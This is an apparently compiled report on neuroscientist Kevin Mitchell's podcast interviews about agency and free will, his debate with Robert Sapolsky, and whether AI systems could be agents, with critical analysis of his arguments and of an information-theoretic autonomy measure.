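# Kevin Mitchell's interviews on agency, free will and AI since Free Agents

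## Kevin Mitchell, Free Agents and what Mitchell means by agency

Kevin Mitchell is a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin. His book *Free Agents: How Evolution Gave Us Free Will*, published in October 2023, argues that living things make real choices and that human free will is an evolved biological capacity. Podcast hosts have interviewed him about it since, and several have asked whether a machine could be an agent too, which the book discusses only in its epilogue. His views on machines follow from his account of bacteria, worms and people.

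He lived outside Philadelphia until he was nine, grew up mostly in Dublin and went to California for his doctorate and postdoctoral work, as he told Templeton Ideas, a podcast of the John Templeton Foundation. He studies how brains get wired and how differences in the wiring relate to psychiatric and neurological disease. He admits he used to dismiss a lot of philosophy. Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who take neuroscience seriously, have inspired him even where he disagrees with them. He also credits Helen Steward and Alicia Juarrero, who write about how the organisation of a system can shape what its parts do.

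### From Innate to Free Agents

Mitchell's earlier book, *Innate* (2018), argued that people do not start as blank slates. Genes and the chance details of how a particular brain develops give each person tendencies they did not choose. Mitchell recalled in Brain Inspired's *BI 175 Kevin Mitchell* (2023) that someone would ask at the end of his talks whether a person with no say over genes or development really decides anything, or is just a "pre programmed kind of meat puppet". He thought the worry was fair and calls it biological fatalism.

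His own field gave him a second reason to write. Experimenters can use optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on and off with light, to make an animal turn left, fall asleep or start hunting, and even to implant a memory. Mitchell told the host, Paul Middlebrooks, that the better this works, the more it looks as if circuits are all there is, and beliefs and intentions play no part in the explanation. *Free Agents* quotes Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who wrote that a person is "no more than" the behaviour of a vast assembly of nerve cells. Mitchell accepts that thinking depends on nerve cells but disputes the "no more than".

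Free Agents starts with the simplest creatures that act, because Mitchell thinks that starting with humans brings in consciousness, morality and culture before anyone has worked out what it is to control behaviour at all.

### Agency and free will

In Big Biology's *Nothing in biology makes sense except through time (with Kevin Mitchell)*, a conversation with the biologists Art Woods and Marty Martin, Mitchell described agency as just the ability of organisms to do things. This excludes planets and electrons, because things happen to them or in them but they don't do anything. A fuller definition, which fits what he says across the interviews, is the capacity of a whole system to make things happen in the world for its own reasons, which need not be conscious. If one of a creature's parts, or something outside it, causes all of its behaviour, the creature isn't acting. He prefers to use the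 word "agency" only for behaviour and not for internal chemical adjustments, though he concedes that this is partly semantics.

Mitchell uses "free will" to mean the human form of agency, which includes planning, impulse control and reflection on one's own motives. He often says "conscious cognitive control" instead, because "free will" comes with so many metaphysical assumptions. Free will in this sense comes in degrees. A baby has very little, tiredness and alcohol reduce it, and some adults have more than others.

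### More than one possible future

Determinism is the view that the present physical state and the laws of physics fix everything that happens next. Indeterminacy means that more than one future is physically possible. Mitchell's account requires indeterminacy, and he thinks the physical world has it. The show notes for Brain Science's *Kevin Mitchell argues for FREE WILL in BS 213* (2023) describe him as siding with the physicists who hold that the universe is not deterministic.

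Mitchell gave Woods and Martin two reasons to doubt that the present completely fixes the future. The first is that the central equation of quantum mechanics gives only probabilities, and the actual outcome is random as far as anyone can tell. The second, which concerns larger things, is that the numbers describing the present would have to be infinitely precise, and he doubts that any physical system contains that much information. The missing digits hardly matter for planetary orbits, but they do for weather. Edward Lorenz ran the same weather model twice, with numbers cut off at a certain decimal place, and got two different outcomes. Mitchell thinks brains are like weather in this respect.

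Neither reason is as strong as he makes it sound. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as many-worlds, are deterministic. Lorenz's computer was also a deterministic machine, so his result shows only that tiny differences grow. The claim that nature lacks the further digits needs separate support. When Woods asked whether the random jostling of molecules might just reflect our ignorance, Mitchell replied that he takes quantum indeterminacy to be fundamental but thinks the source of thermal noise is unknown.

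Mitchell argues that the way a thing is organised can affect what happens only if the lowest-level details leave the outcome partly open, so that organisation can narrow the possibilities. He traces this idea to the Greek philosopher Epicurus and calls the openness "causal slack", a phrase he borrows from the physicist George Ellis. He accepts that a random event in an atom is no more a choice than a determined one. His everyday example is a computer, where the program constrains where the electrons flow without breaking any law of physics. The example is slightly awkward, since a program would do that just as well in a fully determined world. Compatibilists, who hold that free will or moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true, deny that the slack is needed.

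Because Mitchell thinks the future is open, he asks how a living thing made of noisy parts can control what happens next, rather than where its freedom could come from, as philosophers usually ask. Organisms sometimes make use of the noise. An animal fleeing a predator, for example, does better if its zigzags are unpredictable. When a mammal's current plan is failing, a small brainstem region called the locus coeruleus releases noradrenaline into the cortex, which loosens habits and lets the animal consider less obvious options.

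### How staying alive makes things good or bad

A cell takes in energy and does work to keep its contents from drifting into equilibrium with its surroundings, which would mean death. Mitchell's account of how this began follows the origin-of-life researchers Nick Lane and Bill Martin, and he calls it extremely speculative. In this account, chemistry grew more complex in rocky crevices on the seafloor, where natural proton gradients supplied energy. Once this chemistry had a membrane and could generate its own gradient, it could float free. The membrane also partly insulated the cell, so what happened outside no longer automatically happened inside.

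The parts of a bacterium constrain one another. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, the enzymes extract energy from food, and the cell uses that energy to maintain the membrane. For Mitchell, being alive consists of this mutual constraint. On this view, the bacterium is the pattern that persists as its molecules come and go.

Mitchell explained on Templeton Ideas how he derives purpose from persistence. Organisms whose organisation helps them persist outlast the others, so natural selection favours whatever serves that end. Persisting is then the organism's goal, and events have positive or negative value measured against it. Once events have value, signals can have meaning, because a molecule touching a cell can be information about food that the cell uses to approach it. Philosophers use the term normativity for the fact that things can go well or badly for a system, measured against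 a goal of its own, as they cannot for the sun.

Mitchell's argument depends mostly on the step from "persists" to "has persisting as its goal". A sceptic can agree that some arrangements outlast others and still say that organisms merely look goal-directed. Mitchell knows this objection and thinks it is mistaken, but his case against it is more conceptual than experimental. He claims that selection has built a bacterium in a way that serves its goal, not that the bacterium represents the goal internally. Whether that is enough for it to have a goal matters beyond biology, because he later asks what could play the role of survival in a machine.

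### From a bacterium to a four-year degree

When a bacterium swims near sugar, receptor proteins in its membrane bind the sugar on the outside and change shape on the inside. This sets off reactions among other proteins, which end at the flagellum, a long filament whose direction of rotation determines how the cell moves. To follow the sugar to its source, the cell compares the amount now with the amount a moment ago, rather than the amounts at its front and back ends. Even this simple behaviour therefore draws on the cell's recent history.

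That description makes the cell's behavior sound like a reflex. Mitchell attributes this impression to experiments in which researchers hold everything constant except the sugar. Outside the laboratory, the same cell is also responding to temperature, crowding, salinity and its own internal state, and there may be a toxin in the same spot as the food. It has to combine all of this into one movement, so Mitchell treats the whole cell as the agent and the sugar pathway as one of its parts. Combining inputs doesn't seem enough to make something an agent, because an industrial controller does that too. But the controller, on his account, has no stake in the result.

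The bacterium's policies come almost entirely from evolution. It approaches sugar without knowing what sugar is. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about a thousand cells, some 300 of them neurons, does a little more processing between sensing and moving. Some of its neurons add up the good and bad signals, and command neurons for "forwards" and "backwards" inhibit each other until one direction prevails. But the worm detects only what touches it, so it has nothing to plan for. Sight and hearing gave animals something to plan for by letting them detect things at a distance. An animal that can see a predator far away has time to prepare, but it needs many layers of neurons to work out from patterns of light what is there.

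Nervous systems also let individual animals learn. Inherited policies cannot cover every situation, so animals try things, and an action that turned out well becomes more likely the next time. Mitchell treats this reinforcement learning as a key transition. Later, animals became able to predict internally how several options would turn out, without risking their lives by trying them.

People can pursue goals over years. In Persuasion's *Kevin Mitchell on Free Will*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Mitchell gave the example of deciding to go to college. For four years the student has to keep that goal in mind and let it constrain what they do each day, even on evenings when they could do something more enjoyable. This requires the ability to weigh near goals against distant ones and to hold back impulses. The student can also ask in the second year whether the degree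 was a good idea and change course, which no bacterium can do.

Mitchell thinks one could quantify the difference. He cites David Krakauer and Jessica Flack, who measure an organism's autonomy by mutual information, which is how much information its present state gives about its later state. The more information there is, and the further ahead it reaches, the less the environment is controlling the organism. As he states it, the measure could at best rank things already known to be agents, because a stone's present state also predicts its future state very well, even though a stone does nothing.

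### Who decides, the person or the circuits?

On Brain Inspired, Mitchell said that when you make a decision, "you're using your neural circuits". He was responding to the view of many neuroscientists that the circuits active during a decision are making it. Closer to Truth's *Mitchell’s Free Agents* quotes his statement that consciousness and behaviour emerge from "the purely physical workings of the brain", so he does not mean that something non-physical uses the circuits.

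Mitchell objects that "your brain decided, you didn't" assumes a second you, separate from the brain, who should have been in charge. Without that assumption, the activity in the brain's circuits is just what a person's deciding looks like inside the skull. The episode description for EconTalk's *Free Will Is Real (with Kevin Mitchell)* (2025) similarly presents people as agents who use their decision-making mechanism for their own purposes.

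Mitchell has a more technical argument behind the slogan. A neuron may fire whenever its input exceeds a certain rate, whatever the exact timing of the pulses, so detail gets lost at every step. Many different sets of firings can therefore amount to the same higher-level pattern. Mitchell says that one can often change the details without changing what the animal does, whereas changing the pattern does change it. He concludes that the pattern is the cause, and that it has its effect because of what it means to the animal, which is what has reasons, rather than to its neurons. A reductionist could still reply that on any given occasion the pattern just is some particular set of firings, and that those firings were sufficient to produce the behaviour. Mitchell seems to find this objection hard to dismiss. He told Middlebrooks that even after writing the book the question of choice "still just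 niggles at me", because it is hard to get away from the thought that it is all physical machinery working.

Mitchell considers the question from the *Innate* audiences a tougher challenge than physical determinism. He replies that wiring influences what people do but doesn't determine it. A trait such as extraversion shapes how someone adapts to the world over years, but it doesn't contain enough information to dictate a particular action on a particular day. People also choose their friends, surroundings and habits, and those choices change their brains, so adults partly shape their own character. This argument works only if they had some control over those earlier choices. Robert Sapolsky, the Stanford biologist who wrote *Determined*, denies that they ever did. UC Davis Center for Mind and Brain's *Mitchell and Sapolsky Debate* (2024) announced a debate between the two.

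### The main appearances

Stuart Kelter recorded the interview for Delving In's *How Evolution Gave Us Free Will* (2026) on 7 November 2023, within weeks of the book's publication, though its web page carries dates from 2026. The part about AI in Mounk's conversation with Mitchell, The Good Fight's *Kevin Mitchell on Free Will* (2025), is for paying subscribers. Mitchell (2025) was the interviewer in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, where he questioned Robert Yang, whose company Altera built agents out of language models, for the online publication The Transmitter. Mendelspod's undated episode, *Geneticist Kevin Mitchell Attempts to Naturalize Free Will in New Book*, has a chapter headed "Robots and AI".

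| Date | Appearance | Host or partner | Text available | AI discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brain Science | Ginger Campbell | Show notes; transcript for paying supporters | Not mentioned in the notes |
| 3 October 2023 | Brain Inspired | Paul Middlebrooks | Full transcript | Yes, in the last ten minutes |
| 2 November 2023 | Big Biology | Art Woods, Marty Martin | Transcript | Briefly |
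| 7 November 2023 (recorded) | Delving In | Stuart Kelter | Show notes | Not mentioned in the notes |
| 25 October 2024 | UC Davis Center for Mind and Brain | Debate with Robert Sapolsky | Announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| 10 February 2025 | The Transmitter | Mitchell interviewing Robert Yang | Transcript | Yes, throughout |
| 3 May 2025 | The Good Fight | Yascha Mounk | Transcript, partly for subscribers | Yes, in the subscribers' part |
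| 15 December 2025 | EconTalk | Russ Roberts | Episode description | Not mentioned in the description |
| Undated | Templeton Ideas | Tom Burnett | Full transcript | No |

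## October 2023: what a machine would need, on Brain Inspired

With about ten minutes of the Brain Inspired interview left, Middlebrooks asked what an artificial system would need in order to have free will, and whether anyone should want it to. Mitchell started with a different question: what would it need in order to be intelligent? By general intelligence he meant coping with situations unlike the ones a system has learned from. His answer was one long run of speech with a "may" or "might" at almost every turn. Set out in order, it goes like this:

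1. General intelligence needs abstraction. Finding patterns in huge amounts of data isn't enough. The system has to extract principles and categories, so that it can recognise a new situation as being like one it knows.
2. Abstraction needs causal knowledge, because cause and effect are among the relations the system has to grasp.
3. Causal knowledge needs action. A system that only receives data can pick out correlations, but it can't tell which of them reflect causes. It has to intervene in a world and see what changes, though the world could be a simulated one.
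4. Action needs a reason to do one thing rather than another.
5. Reasons need a goal, because something is a reason only relative to an end. For organisms the top goal, or "master utility function", is staying alive.

Mitchell concluded that "to build intelligence, you may have to build an intelligence". If he is right, a machine must have purposes before it can be intelligent, and a generally intelligent tool with no goals may be impossible. People often imagine instead that engineers will make a clever machine first and then decide whether to give it purposes.

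The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from abstraction to causes. Mitchell listed causal relations among the things a system must abstract, but he gave no argument that all abstraction depends on them. He also connected intelligence to action more directly, with the motto "intelligent is as intelligent does", arguing that in nature intelligence benefits a creature only through behaviour that suits new circumstances. That explains why evolution produced intelligence in creatures that act, but it doesn't show that intelligence can't arise in some other way.

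### Could someone else set the goal?

Middlebrooks suggested that engineers could set a machine's "homeostatic set point" from outside. This is the value the machine works to return to, as a thermostat returns a room to 20 degrees. He then asked whether the machine would also have to maintain and regenerate itself, and whether there is something special about life.

Mitchell said he had an intuition, which Middlebrooks shared, that life is special, but he found it hard to articulate. He suggested that staying alive means regenerating the constraints that hold the parts together, and that this gives meaning, purpose and value a reference point. He also thought this kind of organisation was a good base for further levels of control, with internal representations that mean something to the system and inform what it does. He said one could probably build an artificial system like that, but he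 didn't know whether it was the only way. Some other master function might serve, with new goals and subgoals built on top of it. He called it "very much" an open question whether an artificial intelligence would have to be artificial life.

Mitchell never directly answered the suggestion about setting the goal from outside, and his own theory makes it hard to rule out. Bacteria didn't choose survival as a goal but acquired it through natural selection, so an outside origin can't be enough to disqualify a machine's goal. What happens when the system fails to meet its goal seems more important. Earlier in the episode, he described behaviour as one more way of keeping the body within liveable limits. When the oxygen runs out, a cell can switch its metabolism or move to where there is more oxygen. If it does neither, it may die, whereas a thermostat continues to exist even if it fails to warm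 a room.

An engineer could imitate this with a robot that shuts down for good unless it finds its charger. The robot would have something to lose, but it would not meet Mitchell's stricter description, because it doesn't rebuild the parts that keep it going. It seems odd that a self-destruct timer could give a machine purposes, and this may be part of the intuition both men had. But anyone who thinks life is required still has to explain what the rebuilding adds.

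### Putting a number on autonomy

About ten minutes before the discussion of AI, Mitchell cited David Krakauer and Jessica Flack's measure of autonomy. It is the amount of information an organism's present state carries about its later states, and it makes no reference to being alive.

The measure comes from Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, which is about individuals rather than free will. They wanted a procedure that would let visitors to another planet identify individuals without knowing what life there looks like. They propose that individuals are aggregates that carry information from their past into their future.

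The definition uses two ideas from information theory. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about something, in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information, written I, is how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If Sₙ is the system's state now and Sₙ₊₁ its state one step later, then

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ given Sₙ)

Suppose a faulty lamp is on half the time and keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.9 (this is the report's own example, not the paper's). Someone who hasn't seen the lamp has one bit of uncertainty about its next state. Someone who can see it now has only 0.47 bits, so its present state provides 0.53 bits of information about the next one. Two steps ahead, the chance that the lamp is in the same state as now is 0.82, and the information falls to 0.32 bits. Ten steps ahead, that chance is about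 0.55 and the information is under 0.01 bits.

The environment, Eₙ, complicates this. Krakauer and colleagues take everything that system and environment together predict about the system's next state, and divide it up in two ways:

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ given Sₙ)

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ given Eₙ)

In the first line, everything the system's own state predicts is attributed to the system, and the remainder to the environment. In the second, the environment's share is attributed first. The paper uses "organismal individuality" for I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), which is the quantity Mitchell described, and "colonial individuality" for I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ given Eₙ). The environment's extra contribution, I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ given Sₙ), is "environmental determination". When it is zero, the system is informationally closed. The environment may still affect a closed system, but only in ways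 the system's own state already predicts.

Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, objects that mutual information measures association, not causation. If the environment fixes both its own next state and the system's, the system's successive states will be correlated even though none causes the next. Bourrat proposes an interventional version, which measures how much the later state depends on the present one when someone sets the present state from outside.

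The table applies these measures to four simple devices. The examples and arithmetic are again the author's. The weathervane shows the wind's direction one step ago. The wind is either east or west, and it keeps its direction nine times in ten. The push-button lamp switches whenever somebody presses the button, which happens at random half the time.

| Device | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental determination | Bourrat's version |
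|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty lamp | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Weathervane | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Push-button lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin lying on a table | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weathervane gets the same organismal score as the faulty lamp, even though the wind causes all its movement. Colonial individuality and Bourrat's version both correct that. The coin is a harder case. Among many coins, half of them heads up, the side a coin shows now predicts exactly which side it will show tomorrow, or in a thousand years, if nobody touches it. It therefore scores a full bit however far ahead you look. Bourrat's version gives the same result, because turning the coin over changes what it shows later. On Mitchell's reading of the measure, a thing has more agency the further ahead its present state predicts its future, and for the coin that distance is unlimited.

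The number can also be too low. It can never exceed the entropy of the state, so a body temperature that never varied would score zero, even though much of what an organism does to stay alive is keep things like temperature steady.

Krakauer and colleagues don't treat the number as sufficient. They also require robustness, meaning that whatever generates the states should have some way of correcting errors, as homeostasis does. They think this self-preserving quality helps to separate living things from merely physical ones. A chilled mammal shivers until it is warm again, whereas a coin that someone turns over stays turned over. The requirement excludes the coin, but only by introducing a state that the system works to restore, so the measure can't replace the goal in Mitchell's argument.

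A machine could score well on the measure, and Krakauer and colleagues explicitly want to allow for technological systems as individuals. But applying it to an AI system would require deciding whether the system is the model alone, the model with its files and tools, or all of that plus the person giving instructions. The organismal and colonial scores never fall as more is included, and Krakauer's group says that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty on size. Copies are another problem. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), which develops a related measure for patterns in cellular automata (grids of cells that update by fixed rules), starts from the fact that two exact copies have the same content, so no information-theoretic property of that content can tell them apart. Exact copies are common in software because it is easy to duplicate.

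### Abstraction without causes

Mitchell contrasted the agent he had in mind with "a passive system that's just being fed data". AI has changed a lot since then. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

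*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Nobody could have looked this answer up, and connecting that much material to an unsolved problem looks like abstraction in Mitchell's sense.

A human did some of the abstraction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had the search begin in an easier setting and then steered it to another, where he thought two ideas could be combined. He credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. Mitchell asks an intelligent system to carry ideas from one setting to another, and here Alpöge and Claude shared that work. But expert guidance isn't always necessary. Torres also mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October,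 most of them from a single prompt.

Prime numbers don't cause anything, so if Claude's contribution involved abstraction, abstraction doesn't always need causal knowledge. In that case, this step of Mitchell's argument fails as a general claim. He could restrict it to the physical and social world, where acting well does depend on knowing what causes what.

He could also reply that mathematics is only one domain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises recent tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' abilities are still uneven, but these results don't show that a lack of agency is the reason.

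### Bodies and feedback

"Embodied" was one of Mitchell's conditions, with a simulated world as an acceptable substitute. Having a body is different from being able to act and observe the results. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without a body, so advanced mathematics doesn't require one. Work on theorems or software can't show whether a good grasp of physical objects does.

Current software agents do have both action and feedback. An agent can change a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Running the changed program is an intervention of the kind Mitchell wanted, because the agent receives the results of its own change.

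METR's main measure covers work of this sort. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

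According to Newsroom America, the gains in coding and mathematics come from reinforcement learning, a machine version of how animals learn by trial and error. The method works less well where nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or where it takes a long time to find out, as when a researcher picks a new line of research. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The strongest support for Mitchell from recent AI is that systems have improved most where they could act and find out whether it had worked.

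His stronger claim, that a system which only receives data can't know which relations are causal, goes too far. Text contains reports of other people's experiments, so a model can learn from it that smoking causes cancer without running an experiment itself. Observational data can also substitute for an intervention, as Bourrat points out, if one assumes a causal model and the model meets certain conditions. Those assumptions need a source, and action is a good way to check them, but the system using them needn't have checked them itself.

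### Whose goal?

A software agent also has a reason to do one thing rather than another, at least in a thin sense, because a user sets its task and training has favoured actions that complete tasks. This is close to what Middlebrooks suggested in 2023. In the Riemann case, it was Alpöge who had been interested in the problem since his student days. The result shows that a goal set by someone else can be enough for very advanced work.

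That fits Mitchell's remark that some master function other than survival might be enough, but it weakens his conclusion. If a goal supplied by someone else is enough, engineers can build a great deal of intelligence without building something that acts for its own reasons. Mitchell could answer that the real agent was Alpöge and that Claude was a very capable instrument, but this becomes less convincing the longer a system works without anyone steering it. Or he could say that training has given these systems goals after all, so their makers have unintentionally built agents.

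Time horizons can't show which of these answers is right, because a system with ends of its own and one that carries out instructions could both finish the same long task. The Krakauer and Flack measure wouldn't help much either, because an agent that keeps its plan in a file has a present state that predicts its behaviour hours later, but the file may just be doing what the coin does. Watching what a system pursues when its instructions run out or conflict would be more informative. The same question arises for the language-model agents in Minecraft that Mitchell discussed in 2025. Even a stable preference under those conditions wouldn't answer Middlebrooks's question about life, because a system can reliably pursue something without being any worse off when it fails.

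## After publication: how hosts and opponents tested the case for free will

The contrast between organisms that choose and machines that don't holds only if organisms really do choose. After the Brain Inspired interview, Mitchell spent most of his public conversations defending the claim that they do. His main opponent was Robert Sapolsky, whose *Determined* also came out in 2023. The two debated on the podcast Philosophical Trials and again at UC Davis on 25 October 2024. Their first debate took place in 2023, according to the notes for *How to live in a world without free will*, an episode of a Stanford neuroscience podcast. In July 2025 they set out their dispute in the philosophy journal *Teorema*, where Mitchell adapted his part from blog posts dated January and October 2024.

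The psychologist Matt Browne and the anthropologist Chris Kavanagh interviewed Mitchell for Decoding the Gurus' *Interview with Kevin Mitchell on Agency and Evolution* (6 March 2024). The philosophers Philip Goff and Keith Frankish interviewed him for Mind Chat's *Kevin Mitchell* (28 April 2024). The show notes for both list topics but not arguments, and neither mentions AI. Yascha Mounk's conversation with Mitchell (3 May 2025) has a long public transcript, in which Mounk repeatedly raises the same doubts.

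### What genes and circumstance leave over

Sapolsky argues by tracing causes backwards. He told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the chain consists of biology and environment, neither of which you controlled, "all the way down". *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (Sapolsky, 2025) applies this to a customer ordering chocolate ice cream. The smell of chocolate half a minute earlier may have played a part. A miserable day raises stress hormones, which make people less willing to risk a new flavour. Years of experience have altered the customer's brain, genes specify the taste receptors, and the ancestors' way of life affects whether adults in that culture eat dairy. Sapolsky accepts that the customer can choose chocolate, but denies that the customer had any say in becoming someone who would want it.

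This differs from the claim that physics fixed everything at the Big Bang, which Sapolsky rejects. He says that several futures are possible at any moment, but he bases this on chaos theory, and chaos alone only makes the future hard to predict. In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) thinks this puts Sapolsky in a strange position. If the brain's parts are noisy and behaviour still comes out only one way, something at a higher level must be holding it to that outcome. If that something is the person's own beliefs and desires, the obvious candidate, then Sapolsky would be saying that people have no choice because they have so much control over what they do.

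The position is odd but coherent. Someone who always did what their reasons favoured would control their actions, but Sapolsky could still object that they never chose those reasons.

Mitchell's main reply is that influence is not determination, which is also his answer to the worry from *Innate*. The evidence about genes and childhood is statistical. It shows that a factor shifts the odds across many people, not that all the factors together settle what one person does on a particular occasion. In a related complaint, the philosopher John Martin Fischer, reviewing Sapolsky's *Determined* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that Sapolsky blurs the difference between being caused and being deterministically caused. Sapolsky answers that science keeps finding biological causes where people used to see laziness or bad mothering, as with dyslexia and schizophrenia, and that defenders of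 free will should now have to show where it fits. That history is a good reason to expect more causes, but not to think that they fully determine what people do, so Mitchell's reply succeeds on this point.

Mitchell is less convincing when he argues that past causes *couldn't* settle everything. He compares the brain to a court, which needs judges because the constitution, laws and precedents don't produce a sentence from the facts of a new case. Likewise, he says, a brain can't hold preset weights for every consideration in every situation, because the combinations are practically endless, so people have to work out what matters as they go.

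Sapolsky replies that animals deal with endless situations by sorting them into categories. The rule "Don't shove frail old people" has an exception for when a vehicle is speeding toward them, and the exception covers vehicles and streets the person has never seen. He seems right, since a pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before without having the answer stored. Mitchell shows that the brain must work out many of its weights on the spot, but that process could still have only one possible result.

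To rule that out, Mitchell appeals to noise. He writes that thinking could be deterministic only if the underlying physical processes were completely deterministic. That is too strong, because a system can be built to cancel the noise in its parts. The voltages in a computer chip fluctuate, for example, but the circuits still treat each one as a 0 or 1. Mitchell himself says that neurons discard a good deal of low-level detail. Experiments would have to show how much of the noise survives to affect a decision, and the answer probably differs between ordering a drink and keeping a promise.

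### Can people shape the character they act from?

Even if circumstances don't determine each action, they might determine the character behind it. Mitchell answers that adults have partly shaped their own characters. He accuses Sapolsky of circular reasoning for saying that nobody is free now because nobody was free before. Sapolsky says it is just as circular for Mitchell to claim that people choose freely now because they earlier chose to become the sort of person who makes that choice.

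Sapolsky also argues that people can change themselves without free will. His best evidence is a 1974 experiment by the psychologist George Ainslie, in which pigeons could peck a lever for a small amount of food or wait for a larger amount. About 95% pecked. Ainslie then added a second lever that disabled the first, so that a pigeon pecking it would have to wait for the larger reward. About 30% learned to use it to get around their poor self-control.

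Mitchell gave Mounk a similar human example, in which a person who knows they will be tempted to go out drinking puts a hundred euros into their retirement account at the start of the month instead of the end. If the pigeon can arrange its future behaviour without free will, then doing so isn't enough to show that the person has free will. Mitchell would say that the person, unlike the pigeon, can ask whether saving is worth it and what kind of life they are saving for. That's a real difference, but Sapolsky would want to know how the person came to be someone who asks such questions.

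Neither man can win the argument by tracing causes further back. Mitchell does not need a first, wholly self-made choice, because he thinks control comes in degrees and grows during childhood. But at some point a child must have a little control that didn't simply come from its genes and parents, or there is nothing to grow. Mitchell has a fair point that demanding responsibility for every earlier cause would be absurd. He told Mounk that we want "proximal" responsibility, which concerns what you did given your constraints, and why.

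### Why randomness alone would not give control

If the future is open, Mitchell still has to explain how that helps the case for free will. Mounk gave the example of someone who thinks hard about their life and decides to have children. A determinist tells them that this was always going to happen. Someone else tells them, as good news, that it wasn't, and that it happened because one atom happened to bump into another. Mounk couldn't see how that was any better.

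Suppose the person's reasons favour having children, but noise in the brain gives a 90% chance of "yes" and a 10% chance of "no". If the same moment were repeated many times, with the same memories and values, about nine runs in ten would end in "yes". The person is exactly the same in every run up to the moment of decision, so nothing about them explains why a particular run went one way and not the other. Their reasons explain why "yes" was likely. The noise only weakens the connection between those reasons and what they do, so removing it would give them more control.

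In *The place of choice and norms in a world of inevitable events*, Zamora Bonilla (2025) counts random events among the things that do not depend on us. Mitchell agrees that randomness is not enough for free will. He had said on Brain Inspired that a system free of all prior causes would behave randomly and wouldn't be a self. He makes the same criticism of traditional libertarians, the philosophers who hold that free will exists and requires an undetermined world. He thinks they explain where freedom comes from but not where control comes from.

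Mitchell's own answer begins with the noise in an organism's parts. Proteins in a bacterium drift, bind and come loose, and the cell can't manage each of them. It doesn't have to, as long as it gets the food. Natural selection favours arrangements of parts that produce that result reliably. In an animal with a brain, control works at the level of beliefs, predictions and goals. He told Mounk that people weigh these up "for our reasons, not for the reasons of our parts".

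A whole can be more reliable than its parts. Suppose a cell turns left when most of its 1,000 receptors signal "left", and each receptor is right only 60% of the time. When the food is on the left, the chance that fewer than half of the receptors signal correctly is below one in a billion. No single receptor controls the turn, and replacing any one of them would make almost no difference.

This explains how control is possible *despite* randomness, but it doesn't show that control needs randomness, and the cell would do slightly better with perfect receptors. *Sapolsky Freedom and Libertarian Freedom* offers a useful test. Libertarian freedom requires the lack of determination to be part of what makes a decision the person's own, not just that the decision is undetermined and the person made it. The receptor example fails this test. To pass it, Mitchell would have to rely on his broader claim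 that organisation can affect what happens only if physics leaves something open, and that claim is doubtful, as his example of the computer program suggests.

He also mentions cases where noise settles the matter, such as choosing between Coke and Pepsi when you don't care which you have. A random flicker is a good way to pick. His next example is someone torn between proposing to their girlfriend and breaking up with her. He says that either way it will be their decision, with reasons they can defend. But if they could have defended the opposite choice equally well, those reasons don't explain why they proposed instead of breaking up. Sapolsky compares the nervous system to an acting teacher who sets the terms of an improvisation, because it determines when some indeterminism would be useful. Mitchell says something very similar about how animals use noise. They seem to agree on the biology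 here and disagree about whether it amounts to freedom.

### Planets that nobody can predict

Mounk also pointed out that a complex system can look free when it is only hard to predict. Nobody can work out the paths of three bodies orbiting one another far in advance, but it would be strange to conclude that one of them decides where to go next. A brain may be the same kind of system, with far more parts.

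Mitchell answered with the account of noisy parts and control by the whole, which does deal with the planets. He doesn't infer choice from unpredictability. An organism narrows down what could happen until it gets a result that matters to its survival. A planet has no result to aim for, and if a passing star knocked it into a new orbit, nothing in it would work to bring it back.

But an aircraft's autopilot does work to bring the plane back on course, even through gusts that nobody predicted. Mitchell's reply therefore distinguishes organisms from planets but not from machines. It also doesn't show that a brain's decisions are undetermined, which is what Mounk had asked him to explain. Mitchell thinks the openness was already in the physics rather than created by evolution, so this part of the case still depends on his reading of physics.

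### Is this compatibilism after all?

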